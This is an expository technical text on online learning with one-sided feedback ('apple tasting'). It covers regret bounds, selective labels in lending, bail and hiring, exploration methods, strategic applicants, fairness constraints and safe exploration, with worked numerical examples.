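A game can be hard even if most of its actions reveal something. In dynamic pricing, one of Bartók and colleagues' examples, a seller names a price, and the buyer buys if the price is no higher than a secret maximum. The seller sees only whether the buyer buys. The seller loses the difference between the maximum and the price if the buyer buys, and a fixed amount otherwise.

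Suppose the possible prices are 1, 2 and 3, and a lost sale costs 2. Half the buyers would pay at most 1, and the other half at most 3. Prices 1 and 3 each lose an average of 1 per buyer, and price 2 loses 1.5.

To compare prices 1 and 3 in general, the seller has to know how many buyers have a maximum of 1 and how many a maximum of 2, because the difference in loss between the prices depends on the group. Price 1 always sells, so it reveals nothing. At price 3, both groups refuse. Only price 2 separates them, and at this mixture it is worse than both 1 and 3. The regret therefore grows as T^(2/3), as it does with the paid test.

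### Feedback graphs

Alon and colleagues describe the same kind of problem with a graph. Each action is a point, and an arrow from action i to action j means that a learner that chooses i sees the loss of j. An arrow from an action to itself means that the learner sees the loss it has just incurred. There are three types of graph:

- **Strongly observable.** Every action either has an arrow to itself or receives arrows from all the other actions. The regret grows as √(αT), up to logarithms, where α is the size of the largest set of actions with no arrows between them.
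- **Weakly observable.** Every action receives at least one arrow, but some action does not meet the stronger condition. The regret grows as δ^(1/3)·T^(2/3), up to logarithms, where δ is the smallest number of actions that together reveal the losses of all the weakly observable ones.
- **Unobservable.** Some action receives no arrows. The regret grows in proportion to T.

In apple tasting, tasting has an arrow to itself and one to discarding. Discarding has no outgoing arrows, but it receives one from tasting, the only other action. The graph is therefore strongly observable, with α = 1. (In Alon and colleagues' story, the taster bites the apples it discards and ships the others unseen, which gives the same graph with the names swapped.) In the paid-test game, shipping and discarding each receive an arrow from the test but not from each other, so the graph is weakly observable, with δ = 1.

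Discarding meets the strong condition only because apple tasting has a single way to refuse an apple. Suppose the plant can also send an apple for juice without looking inside, and one taste still reveals the losses of all three actions. Discarding now receives an arrow from tasting but not from juicing, so the graph is only weakly observable and the rate rises to T^(2/3). The hard case is a stream in which discarding and juicing are almost equally good and tasting is clearly worse, because the learner can compare the first two only by tasting.

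A learner can reach the faster rate without seeing its own loss. Alon and colleagues give the example of a police officer who chooses one of K places to stand each day. Criminals run away unnoticed when they see the officer, and in the evening the officer gets a report of all the crimes that happened elsewhere. The officer learns what standing in each of the other places would have prevented, but not whether standing in the chosen place prevented anything. The regret is still at most 5√(T ln K), the same rate as with full information.

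These theorems describe how regret grows over long streams, and they are less informative about any particular length. For apple tasting with 10,000 apples, EXP4.AT with "always taste" and "always discard" as its two experts has a regret of at most 250. If the labels are fair coin flips, no learner can expect a regret below about 40, even if it sees every label. For the paid test, the analysis of Alon and colleagues' algorithm, Exp3.G, gives an upper limit of about 1,575. The coin-flip argument also applies here and gives a lower limit of about 40, while their general lower bound gives only about 3. The proofs therefore don't show how much worse the paid test is at 10,000 apples, although it must be worse on long enough streams.

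### Competing with a fixed action or with a set of rules

A learner can have small regret against fixed actions and still make many mistakes. Suppose half the apples are good and their colour shows which ones. Over 10,000 rounds, tasting everything and discarding everything each lead to 5,000 mistakes, so a learner with zero regret against these two actions also makes 5,000. Raman and colleagues point to this difference between partial monitoring, where the learner competes with the best action, and their own setting, where it competes with the best rule in a hypothesis class.

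Always taking the same action is also a rule. In the colour example, rule A tastes every apple and rule D discards every apple. Adding rules B and C raises the upper limit on EXP4.AT's regret from 250 to about 353, but the best of the four rules may make no mistakes when A and D each make 5,000.

With apple-tasting feedback, adding rules does not turn an easy problem into a hard one, meaning one with the T^(2/3) rate. If two rules disagree about an apple, one of them recommends tasting it, so one of the two recommended actions always reveals the outcome, as in the game with fixed actions. At the packing plant, by contrast, two rules could disagree about whether to ship or discard an apple, and neither action would reveal which rule was right.

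*Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (2026) studies *partial monitoring* with features when cases arrive at random from a fixed distribution. In locally observable games, its regret bound scales as √T times a factor for how hard it is to estimate the relevant quantities from data, up to logarithmic terms.

When the learner competes with fixed actions, the √T comes from noise, which can keep even a learner that sees every label from telling which of two close actions is better. If one of the two actions were always right, a single taste would show which one. The realizable setting has no noise. When exactly one of unlimited kinds of apple is good, mistakes grow as √T only because the learner doesn't see the labels of the apples it discards.

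### Treating silence as a label

In the feedback matrix, a star is a symbol like any other. *Ambiguous Online Learning* translates apple tasting in a similar way for classes of rules, with the label 1 in place of the star. The learner names the set of labels it considers possible, and then one label arrives. Naming only 1 stands for tasting, and naming both labels stands for discarding.

A learner that names only 1 and then receives a 0 was overconfident. This corresponds to biting a rotten apple, and the learner sees its mistake. A learner that names both labels when the true rule allows only 1 was underconfident, which corresponds to discarding a good apple. It receives a 1, which every rule allows, so it learns nothing.

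The translation shows that, in the realizable setting, the best deterministic learner makes the same worst-case number of mistakes in both problems, for every hypothesis class and every number of rounds. It also gives a lower bound of √T mistakes over T rounds, rounded down, for any class whose mistakes are not bounded by a constant. When exactly one of an unlimited number of kinds is good, a deterministic taster must therefore make at least 100 mistakes over 10,000 apples in the worst case, and the deterministic learner described earlier makes at most 199.

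The equality also shows that a deterministic apple taster can learn only from rotten bites without weakening its worst-case guarantee. The translated learner receives a 1 both when it tastes a good apple and when it discards one, so it can't use the information that a bite was good, yet it still achieves the best possible guarantee. Chase and Mehalel's learner already works this way, removing experts only after it tastes a rotten apple.

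## What happens in spam filtering, lending and hiring, where refused cases are never checked?

The learners in the previous sections either taste some apples that they expect to be rotten or keep count of what they have refused. Many working systems do neither. They fit a model to the cases they accepted, use it to judge new cases, and refit it when the outcomes come in. Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020) call this greedy learning in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, and regard it as one of the two default approaches in practice, along with fitting a model once and leaving it alone. A greedy learner can refuse a whole group by mistake, and it then gets no more data about that group.

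### Two groups with the same repayment rate

Suppose a lender gains 1 when a borrower repays and loses 1 when a borrower defaults, so it should lend to any group in which more than half would repay. It knows only whether an applicant belongs to group A or group B. It makes ten trial loans to each group, then keeps lending to a group as long as at least half of that group's loans so far have ended in repayment. All the numbers are invented:

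| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True repayment rate | 60% | 60% |
| Repaid, out of ten trial loans | 7 | 4 |
| Lender's estimate | 70% | 40% |
| Next decision | Lend | Refuse |
| Likely estimate after 1,000 more applicants | About 60% | 40% |

About 600 of the next 1,000 applicants from group B would have repaid, and the lender misses a profit of about 200. Its files don't show this, so anyone who reads them will conclude that group A is the better risk.

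A lender can shut out a group that deserves credit through a little bad luck. A group that repays 60% of the time has a 17% chance of repaying four or fewer of its ten trial loans. It can also have a bad run later, and the lender refuses it for good as soon as its record drops below half. In total, the chance that the lender eventually shuts the group out is 41% with ten trial loans and about 3.5% with 100.

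A lender that wrongly accepts a group can correct the mistake, because it sees whether the loans are repaid. If a group repays only 40% of the time but starts with seven repayments out of ten, the lender makes 25 more loans on average before the record drops below half, with about 5 more defaults than repayments among them. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) calls wrong refusals self-fulfilling and wrong acceptances self-correcting.

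Jiang and colleagues prove that the problem isn't limited to tiny samples. In their example, one type of applicant makes up a tenth of the population, shares no features with the rest, and has a true value only slightly above the cutoff for acceptance. Even if the learner starts with a random sample that includes this type, there is a fixed chance that it estimates the type's value to be below the cutoff. It then never sees another label for the type, and its loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They note that this can happen when a population has two subgroups whose features barely overlap. If the features do overlap, the learner can get some information about the refused group from people it accepts.

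### Trying to learn from past decisions

Often the only data available is a record of past decisions. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studies such records, in which a case has a label only if somebody chose to act. Its main example is bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases them.

A method called contraction compares a risk model with human judges by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants (the figures are invented). The lenient judge releases 900. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 120 fail to return to court. The method starts with the lenient judge's 900, whose outcomes are all known, and counts the 100 that the model rates riskiest as jailed. If only 90 of the remaining 800 failed to return, the model did better than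 the strict judge at the same release rate.

This works even if the judges noticed things that aren't on file, but it depends on the judges seeing similar defendants. It also can't assess a model that would release people whom even the lenient judge jailed.

When labels are missing and a judge sees more than the file records, the method in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can give only a range for how well an algorithm could do under certain loss functions. Getting a single answer requires assuming that release is unrelated to the outcome among defendants with the same recorded features, and that every kind of defendant has some chance of release. The lender's treatment of group B violates the second assumption, because after the trial loans nobody in that group has any chance of a loan.

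This is also why giving more weight to underrepresented cases, the usual correction for a biased sample, doesn't help. If the lender has never accepted anyone of a given type, there is nobody to give more weight to. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard corrections often fail on selective labels even when the file records everything the decision-makers saw. It proposes adding data based on cases where experts consistently agree. That is reasonable if the experts are right, but if every loan officer refuses group B for the same bad reason, the added data would reinforce the mistake.

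Medicine has the same problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that researchers have studied it for decades as verification bias, in which a test's measured accuracy is off because only some patients get the definitive test. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) covers predicting recovery after cardiac arrest. If doctors stop treatment because they expect no recovery, nobody finds out whether they were right. The method uses ordinary accuracy measures for patients whose outcome is certain. For the others, it uses experts' guesses about what would have happened and treats those guesses as imperfect.

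In hiring, it is easy to make things worse by recording the missing outcomes as failures. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, breaks the chance of an observed success into three parts:

$$P(\text{seen})\times P(\text{acted on}\mid\text{seen})\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{acted on})$$

Suppose a platform shows recruiters half the candidates from one pool and a tenth of those from another. In both pools, recruiters hire 10% of the people they see, and 60% of the hires do well. Successful hires then make up 3% of the first pool and 0.6% of the second. A model that counts everyone who wasn't hired as a failure will rate the second pool five times worse, although the hires from both pools are equally good. The review recommends marking the outcomes of people who weren't hired as missing.

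A company does better if it can still check some of its refused cases. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a production content-quality system that sends suspicious items to reviewers and passes the rest automatically. Reviewers also audit some of the passed items, and each audited item counts as 1/q items, where q is the probability that it is audited.

For example, suppose reviewers find 300 bad items among 1,000 suspicious ones, and the system passes the other 9,000. An audit of 1% of those, or 90 items, finds two bad ones. Each stands for 100 items, so the system has missed an estimated 200 of 500 bad items, or 40%. Without this weighting, the miss rate would appear to be two out of 302, or 0.7%. The estimate is rough, since one bad item in the audit would have given 25% and three would have given 50%, but the audit can reveal misses that the suspicious items alone could not.

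### Giving uncertain cases the benefit of the doubt

An audit chooses cases at random. Other methods concentrate on the cases about which the learner knows least. Here is what three of them would do with the next applicant from group B, after four repayments out of ten:

| Method | Calculation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Refit only | 4/10 = 40% | Refuse |
| Add a bonus for uncertainty | 40% + 1/√10 = 72% | Lend |
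| Add pretend repayments | One applicant: 5/11 = 45%. Two at once: 6/12 = 50% | Refuse one, lend to two |
| Draw a plausible rate at random | 27% chance that the rate drawn is above half | Lend 27% of the time |

The uncertainty bonus comes from Jiang and colleagues. Their learner accepts a case x when

$$\hat y(x)+\rho\sqrt{x^{\top}A^{-1}x}>c$$

where ŷ(x) is the predicted value and c is the cutoff. The matrix A summarizes the features of every case accepted so far, and the square root is large when few of them resemble x. In the two-group example it is just 1/√n for a group with n loans. The table uses ρ = 1, which is an arbitrary choice. If group B kept repaying at 40%, the lender would stop after about 100 loans, but at 60% the estimate would recover. In the actual algorithm ρ also grows slowly over time, so a refused group eventually gets another chance.

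The cumulative loss of this method grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors. The paper's version of fitting once accepts everyone at first and then freezes the model, and the guaranteed upper bound on its loss grows as T^(2/3).

They tested the method on ten public data sets, including income, bank marketing and credit records. They trained a starting model on 5% of each set, streamed the rest, and averaged the results over ten random splits. The loss from a wrong decision is the distance between the cutoff and the value that a model fitted to all the data predicts for the case. The table shows part of the results, with the cutoff set so that half the cases fall below it. Random acceptance is a variant of the apple-tasting conversion in which the chance of a forced acceptance falls over time.

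| Data and model | Greedy | Random acceptance | Same bonus for everyone | Uncertainty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, linear | 239.5 | 211.7 | 162.3 | 144.9 |
| Bank marketing, linear | 164.2 | 117.9 | 86.3 | 74.6 |
| Eye state from brain signals, linear | 256.5 | 175.8 | 96.9 | 119.7 |
| Income, logistic | 43.5 | 43.5 | 43.4 | 42.6 |
| Bank marketing, logistic | 23.2 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 23.2 |

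Across both models and two cutoffs, the uncertainty bonus had the lowest loss in 33 of 40 comparisons. But much of the gain over greedy learning comes from simply accepting more cases, since giving every case the same bonus also does well. With logistic models on the two largest data sets, there is almost no gain. The comparison also favors every method except greedy learning, because Jiang and colleagues tuned the amount of exploration separately for each. A real lender couldn't do this, since it doesn't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

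### Pretend repayments

Pacchiano and colleagues wanted a method that works for neural networks, where uncertainty is harder to calculate. Theirs, called PLOT, asks whether the model would accept an applicant if it had already seen that applicant repay:

1. Train a model on the accepted cases.
2. From the new batch, pick a random share of the applicants whom the model would refuse.
3. Add them to the data as if they had repaid, and train a copy of the model on the result.
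4. Accept whoever the copy predicts will repay, then delete the pretend labels and record the real ones.

A few pretend repayments can change the copy's decision if the training data contain few defaults by similar applicants, but if they contain many, the copy still refuses the loan.

PLOT was tested on the income and bank data, and on pictures of handwritten digits where only fives count as good. The results were averaged over five runs, each with 2,000 batches of 32 cases. PLOT was competitive with the alternatives on the first two data sets and better on the digits, and its results varied less than those of greedy learning or NeuralUCB, a method that adds an uncertainty bonus to a neural network. Among cases that the ordinary model would refuse, PLOT was three to five times more likely to accept a good one than a bad one, whereas a coin flip would accept both equally often.

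PLOT's regret is also guaranteed to grow only logarithmically, provided that every applicant's chance of repaying is some distance from one half. The guarantee also assumes that the weight on the pretend labels grows over time, whereas the experiments kept it at 1. As the two-group table shows, a single pretend label with a weight of 1 may not be enough to get a refused group accepted. Pacchiano and colleagues warn that their results may not hold when the applicants change over time.

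### Exploring too much

Grant and Leslie study Thompson sampling, which picks a rule at random, in proportion to how plausible each rule is given the data, and then acts as if that rule were true. This gives the 27% for group B in the table if the lender starts by treating every repayment rate as equally likely. As loan outcomes come in, the range of plausible rates narrows and the lender explores less. Grant and Leslie prove that the average regret of Thompson sampling grows no faster than √(dT log T), where d is the number of features.

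They simulated 500 cases with five features and 1,000 cases with 20, repeating each simulation 50 times. One of their examples is a bank that can investigate a transaction to see whether it is fraudulent, so here are the results in those terms:

| Method | Share of investigated cases that are fraud | Share of fraud investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 93%, 89% | 90%, 88% |
| Information-directed sampling | 94%, 91% | 94%, 92% |
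| Greedy, with 10% random choices | 93%, 88% | 91%, 87% |
| Confidence bounds | 74%, 53% | 100%, 100% |

Information-directed sampling weighs the expected loss from an investigation against how much it would reveal, and it had the lowest regret in both simulations. The confidence-bound method has a good theoretical guarantee, but its bounds stayed so wide over these short streams that it investigated almost everything. A lender that approved almost every applicant would find nearly every good borrower but also make a lot of bad loans.

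Greedy learning with a little randomness performs nearly as well as Thompson sampling here, though its regret appeared to keep growing steadily. Grant and Leslie note that other researchers have also found that greedy learners do well when the cases are varied enough. The learner then explores by accident, because it learns about the cases it refuses from the ones it accepts.

Sculley (2007), in *Practical learning from one-sided feedback*, had already found something similar with spam filters whose users never look in the spam folder. One-sided feedback can severely impair a classical learner such as the Perceptron, which adjusts only after a mistake. Such a filter is corrected only when it delivers spam, so each correction makes it stricter. The apple-tasting conversion fixes this by delivering some suspected spam at random, but Sculley found that it can collect more labels than it needs.

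Two other approaches could do significantly better. One uses the filter's score for a message to decide whether to request a label. The other uses an unmodified learner designed to separate the two classes by a margin. Because this learner also adjusts after correct decisions that were too close, a legitimate message that it only just delivered can make it more lenient. Jiang and colleagues' results partly conflict with this, since random acceptance beat greedy learning on several of their data sets. Their proof suggests that a learner can't rely on accidental exploration when the refused group has little in common with anyone it accepts.

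### Applicants who adapt to the rule

So far the applicants have been passive, but people change what they submit when they know how a lender decides. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies populations that shift in response to a published model, and treats fitting only the accepted cases as a naive solution there too. Harris, Podimata and Wu (2023), in *Strategic Apple Tasting*, look at individual applicants. In each round:

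1. The lender publishes its rule.
2. An applicant arrives and may alter their features by a total distance of at most δ. They do this only if it gets them accepted, and they alter no more than they need to.
3. The lender sees the altered features and decides.
4. If it accepts, it sees a noisy return, which depends on the applicant's true features. If it refuses, it gets a fixed, known return and learns nothing.

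Suppose loans are profitable for applicants whose true credit score is at least 600, and applicants can raise their score by up to 30 points without becoming more likely to repay. The lender can set its cutoff at 630, because all applicants with a true score of at least 600 can reach it and no others can.

The lender still has to find the true cutoff, and its data are now unreliable. Someone who shows exactly 630 may have a true score anywhere from 600 to 630. Someone who shows 650 must have that score, because they would have got the loan without changing anything. Harris and colleagues' algorithm first accepts a few applicants regardless of their features and uses them to estimate the value of each feature. After that, it therefore updates its estimates only from applicants strictly above the shifted cutoff. They show that if it used all the accepted cases, its estimates would stay wrong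 however much data came in, even if only a constant fraction of applicants had altered their features.

Strategic regret compares the lender with the best fixed rule in a world where everyone tells the truth. If applicants arrive at random and are diverse enough, this regret grows as √T. After the start, the algorithm relies on this diversity instead of exploring deliberately.

The drawback is that with many features, few applicants are far enough above the cutoff for the lender to trust their data. The guarantee therefore contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of features. An alternative is to accept everyone for a while, so that nobody has a reason to alter anything, then fix a rule. Combining the two gives expected regret of order

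$$\min\Bigl\{\frac{d^{5/2}}{(1-\delta)^{d/2}}\sqrt T,\;\; d\,T^{2/3}\Bigr\}$$

up to logarithms, where d is the number of features and the feature vectors are scaled to length 1. With ten features and δ = 0.1, the second term is smaller until there are about 24 billion applicants, if we ignore constants and logarithms. So for any realistic lender, the better guarantee comes from accepting everyone at first.

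If an adversary chooses the applicants, the bound rises to T^((d+1)/(d+2)). For ten features and 10,000 applicants, that is about 4,600, again ignoring constants. EXP4.AT, the expert-weighting algorithm described earlier, can assign a loss to every expert after one taste, but that approach fails here because the lender sees what an applicant submitted under one rule and generally can't tell what they would have submitted under another.

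### Who pays for exploration?

In the two-group example, 100 trial loans to a group that repays 40% of the time cost the lender 20 on average. Wrongly refusing a group that repays 60% of the time costs 0.2 per applicant, which adds up to more than 20 once more than 100 of them apply. A lender that expects only a few applicants from a small group therefore has little reason to find out whether they would repay.

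This calculation leaves out the harm a refusal does to the applicant, and so does the loss Jiang and colleagues use. In their hiring example, the company's loss from turning down a good candidate is the profit it would have made. They point out that undersampling can systematically disadvantage minority groups, but their method reduces that harm only as a side effect of serving the company's interest.

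Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*, limit how unequally the learner may treat two groups, even while it explores. In lending, people who would default must be about equally likely to get a loan whichever group they belong to. A lender that made exploratory loans only to group B would break this rule, because B's would-be defaulters would be more likely to get loans. Their algorithm therefore begins by accepting everyone, which treats both groups the same, and uses the results to work out which lending rules stay within the limit.

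The longer it does this, the more precisely it can measure fairness. For any α between ¼ and ½, it can keep its regret to order T^(2α) and exceed the allowed gap between the groups by at most order T^(−α). For 10,000 applicants, ignoring constants, α = ¼ gives a regret of 100 and an excess of 10 percentage points, while α = 0.4 gives a regret of about 1,600 and an excess of 2.5 points. They prove that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off.

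The lender can't check fairness using only the people it accepted, because the share of good applicants refused among them is always zero, for every group. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that disparities measured this way are a flawed target and uses a second model to predict the missing labels. But if that model learned only from group B's ten trial loans, it would predict a 40% repayment rate for the group and make the refusals look justified.

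Strategic applicants also create a burden for people who deserve the loan. With the cutoff at 630, someone with a true score of 610 has to spend effort raising it to get a loan they should have got anyway. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that their rule forces some applicants to do this, but their measure of regret counts only the lender's returns, not the applicants' effort.

Exploration can harm people who have no part in the decision. Bechavod and colleagues list predictive policing among their applications. Police detect unreported crimes only in the areas they patrol, so exploration means sending officers to areas where the model doesn't predict crime. In their bail example, exploration means releasing people the model classifies as dangerous. Their loss function gives the same weight to a released defendant who commits another crime as to a harmless one who stays in jail.

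## What if tasting one bad apple is intolerable?

Most of the bounds so far add both kinds of mistake together, so they can hide whether the learner did any harm. The class with one good kind, with the conversion that explores with probability 0.01, is an example. If all 10,000 apples are rotten, the learner expects 100 mistakes, all of them rotten bites. If all 10,000 are of the good kind, it expects about 99 mistakes, all of them good apples it skipped. The totals are nearly equal, but if a rotten bite could poison the taster, the first result would be much worse.

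### Putting a price on a rotten bite

Suppose a rotten bite costs c and a missed good apple still costs 1. Raman and colleagues bound each kind of mistake separately when they prove the conversion, so we only need to multiply two of their three terms by c. They don't state this weighted version, but it follows directly from their proof:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]\le c\,M_+ + c\,pT + \frac{M_-}{p}$$

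The best exploration probability is now p = √(M−/(cT)), which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]\le c\,M_+ + 2\sqrt{c\,T\,M_-}$$

The learner makes about √(T·M−/c) exploratory tastes. With one good kind, M+ is 0 and M− is 1, so over 10,000 apples the numbers are:

| Cost of a rotten bite, c | p | Exploratory tastes | Good apples missed (at most) | Guaranteed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
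| 100 | 0.001 | 10 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

In the last row, the learner tastes one apple to explore, on average. The guarantee allows a loss of 20,000 there, while a learner that discards every apple can lose at most 10,000. For this class, the guarantee improves on discarding everything only when c is below 2,500.

The table is calculated as if every apple tasted for exploration were rotten. A taste adds c to the loss only if the apple is rotten, so if one in ten of the apples the learner would otherwise refuse were rotten, ten exploratory tastes at c = 100 would add about 100 instead of 1,000. The learner can't plan on that, because it doesn't know what fraction of those apples are rotten.

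The loss c from tasting a bad apple also changes which full-information learner to convert. With a million shades of apple and a single cut-off, the best choice at c = 1 was to allow three false negatives and up to 70 false positives. At c = 100, the best choice is to allow six false negatives and up to 26 false positives, but the guaranteed bound on total loss is still about 7,500. At c = 1,000 no choice helps, because the limit on false positives never falls below the Littlestone dimension of 19, and 19 rotten bites would already lose more than discarding every apple.

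A better way of exploring wouldn't solve this. Suppose there is only one kind of apple, and the 10,000 copies are either all good or all rotten. One taste settles everything, so the learner only has to choose the probability q that it ever takes that taste. If the apples are rotten, it expects to lose at least qc. If they are good, it expects to lose at least (1 − q)T. Tasting the first apple with probability q, and otherwise discarding the whole stream, achieves both minimums. The two losses are equal at q = T/(c + T):

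| c | Chance of ever tasting | Expected cost, whether the apples are good or rotten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 99 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 9,901 |

As the price rises, the best learner all but stops tasting, and it loses nearly all the good apples if they were good.

### A learner that takes no risks

Suppose the labels come without noise from one rule in the class, and the learner must never eat a rotten apple, whichever rule that is. The learner can then taste an apple only if every rule in the version space (the rules that fit all the labels so far) classifies it as good. If any of these rules classifies the apple as rotten, that rule could be the true one, and the learner would eat a rotten apple.

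A learner that follows this policy never learns anything:

1. The true rule is always in the version space, because it fits every label.
2. The learner tastes only apples that every rule in the version space calls good. The true rule is one of those rules, so the apple is good.
3. Every rule in the version space predicted that label, so the learner can't eliminate any of them.
4. When the learner discards an apple, it sees no label, so it can't eliminate any rules then either.

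The version space is therefore the same after a million apples as it was at the start. It alone determines which apples the learner may taste, so the set of permitted apples never grows.

With the four colour rules, the learner never tastes anything, because every apple is rotten under rule D. If it knew that only B and C were possible, it could eat red apples, which are good under both rules. But eating them would never reveal whether half-red apples are good.

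The learner cannot find out about doubtful apples by tasting similar ones that are safe, because a taste that is certain to be harmless gives no new information. Tasting a red apple can help the learner choose between two possible rules only if they disagree about red apples. In that case one of them calls red apples rotten, so the learner may not taste them.

This policy is useless because feedback is one-sided. If every label were visible, the same learner would make at most three false negatives with the colour rules, because it would learn from the apples it discards. The conversion makes it usable under apple tasting only by randomly tasting some apples it would otherwise discard.

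Accepting a small chance of harm hardly helps. In the game with a single kind of apple, nothing the learner sees before its first taste depends on whether the apples are good, so the chance that it ever tastes one is the same if they are good as if they are bad. If it must keep the chance of tasting a bad apple to 1%, it has at most a 1% chance of discovering that the apples are good.

The problem is just as hard when labels are noisy, though the proof is different. Suppose one rule gives red apples a 99% chance of being good and another gives them 95%. Tasting red apples helps to tell these rules apart, but under either rule the learner will occasionally bite a rotten one.

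The proof assumes that the learner is allowed no rotten bites, that a bite reveals only "good" or "rotten", and that labels come only from the learner's own bites. If one of these assumptions fails, a learner can make progress.

### Allowing a few rotten bites

Littlestone and Long's constraints on the two kinds of mistake can be linear inequalities, such as a requirement that ten times the number of false positives plus the number of false negatives not exceed 50. Their learner sees every label, so even a strict limit can be easy to meet. If only one kind of apple is good, for example, the learner can make no false positives and only one false negative.

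Under apple tasting, the same class gives a very different trade-off between rotten apples eaten and good apples missed. Suppose a deterministic learner may eat at most *a* rotten apples out of *T*. The adversary can repeat the earlier block argument with *a* + 1 equal blocks. If the learner tastes an apple from every block, they may all be rotten, which would exceed its limit. It must therefore refuse a whole block and risk missing *T*/(*a* + 1) good apples, rounded down.

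The deterministic learner described earlier for this class achieves exactly that if it discards the first T/(a + 1) apples of each kind before it tastes one. Over 10,000 apples, the exchange is:

| Rotten bites allowed | Good apples missed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 5,000 |
| 9 | 1,000 |
| 99 | 100 |

If the learner may taste only a fixed number of bad apples, however large, the number of good apples it misses grows in proportion to T. To achieve the usual √T rate, the learner must let the number of bad apples it tastes grow with T.

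For other classes, the learner can avoid missing any good apples if its allowance is at least AL₁, the depth of the deepest width-1 apple tree. It does this by tasting whenever any surviving rule calls the apple good. If the allowance a is smaller, the adversary can use the block argument along that tree to make a deterministic learner miss at least T/(a + 1) good apples, rounded down. For the colour rules AL₁ is 3, so a learner that may eat three rotten apples need not miss any good ones, while one that may eat only two can be made to miss 3,333 out of 10,000. An allowance is therefore useful only if whoever sets it knows the class well enough to choose a value of at least AL₁ and can accept that many rotten bites.

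Some later work limits the rate of harmful mistakes instead of their number. *Online Classification with Specificity Constraints*, by Bernstein, Mannor and Shimkin, combines several classifiers and keeps the share of negative cases that the learner wrongly accepts below a threshold. The limit holds only on average and in the long run. With a threshold of 1%, a learner that meets 10,000 rotten apples may eat about 100 of them, and it may eat many of those early.

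Their method also needs one classifier that stays below the threshold on its own. Bernstein and colleagues note that one can always add an artificial classifier that accepts every case with the same small probability, though this may weaken the guarantee on the cases the learner ought to accept. In their setting the learner sees every label, so the method can't be used for apple tasting without changes.

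Even when the learner sees every label, it can be impossible to limit harm while making few mistakes overall. In *Online Learning with Primary and Secondary Losses*, Blum and Shao (2020) give the example of a recruiter who minds both kinds of mistake equally, while applicants mind being wrongly turned away. They ask whether the recruiter can do about as well as the best expert on total mistakes, and not much worse than the worst expert on the mistakes that hurt applicants.

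Their counterexample has two experts and two possible futures. Over 9,600 rounds, it gives these expected mistakes, with the harmful ones in brackets:

| Rounds | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 2,800 (300) | 3,000 (0) |
| Second half, future X | 3,600 (0) | 2,400 (600) |
| Second half, future Y | 2,800 (300) | 3,000 (0) |

Neither expert ever makes more than 600 harmful mistakes. A learner that follows expert 1 in the first half makes 300 harmful mistakes by the midpoint. If future X arrives, it can switch to expert 2 and finish with 900 harmful mistakes, or stay with expert 1 and make 1,000 more mistakes overall than expert 2. A learner that follows expert 2 from the start avoids this problem, but in future Y it falls 200 mistakes behind expert 1 in the first half. Blum and Shao prove that no mixture of these plans works, because either the excess harmful mistakes or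 the excess total mistakes always grow in proportion to T.

The difficulty is that harm can arrive in bursts. If each expert's harmful mistakes stay close to the permitted average over every stretch of rounds, a learner that rarely switches between experts can keep both excesses small relative to T. Apple tasting adds a further problem because the learner can't see all the experts' losses after every round.

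### Measuring how safe an action is

A yes-or-no label doesn't show how close an apple came to being rotten. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) considers problems in which each trial gives a number, and every trial must score above a safety threshold. One application is choosing electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad choice may hurt. The paper's algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from settings known to be safe and works outwards.

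Suppose a therapist wants to find the best strength of stimulation, the patient's comfort must never fall below 5, and comfort changes by at most 2 for each unit of strength. These numbers are invented, and for now the measurements are exact. Strength 1 is known to be safe:

| Strength tried | Comfort measured | Margin above 5 | Safe up to strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 4.5 |
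| 4.5 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 0.4 | 5.2 |

At strength 1, comfort is 4 above the limit. Raising the strength by two units can lower comfort by at most 4, so the therapist knows strength 3 is safe before anyone has tried it. The safe steps get shorter as comfort approaches the limit. If the patient had answered only "fine" at strength 1, the therapist could not have justified even a small step, because the patient would also have said "fine" at a comfort of 5.01, just above the limit.

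Strength 1 is safe under every function that fits the data, but its comfort level differs from one function to another. A trial at strength 1 does no harm and still rules out some of these functions, so the earlier proof doesn't apply.

Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt uses a lower confidence bound ℓ(x), a value that f(x), the true score of setting x, almost certainly exceeds. It treats an untried setting x′ as safe if some setting x that it already considers safe satisfies

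$$\ell(x)-\Lambda\,d(x,x')\ge\tau$$

where d is the distance between the two settings and τ is the safety threshold. The number Λ, the Lipschitz constant, is the most that f can change per unit of distance. The confidence bounds come from a Gaussian process, a probability model of smooth functions that gives every untried setting a prediction and a measure of uncertainty.

Within the safe set, the algorithm marks the settings that might be best and those that, if tried, might show that more settings are safe. It then tries the marked setting whose outcome is most uncertain.

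SafeOpt subtracts uncertainty instead of adding a bonus for it, as the lender in the previous section did, because here the trial itself is dangerous. Sui and colleagues tested GP-UCB, an algorithm that adds such a bonus, and found that it didn't stay safe.

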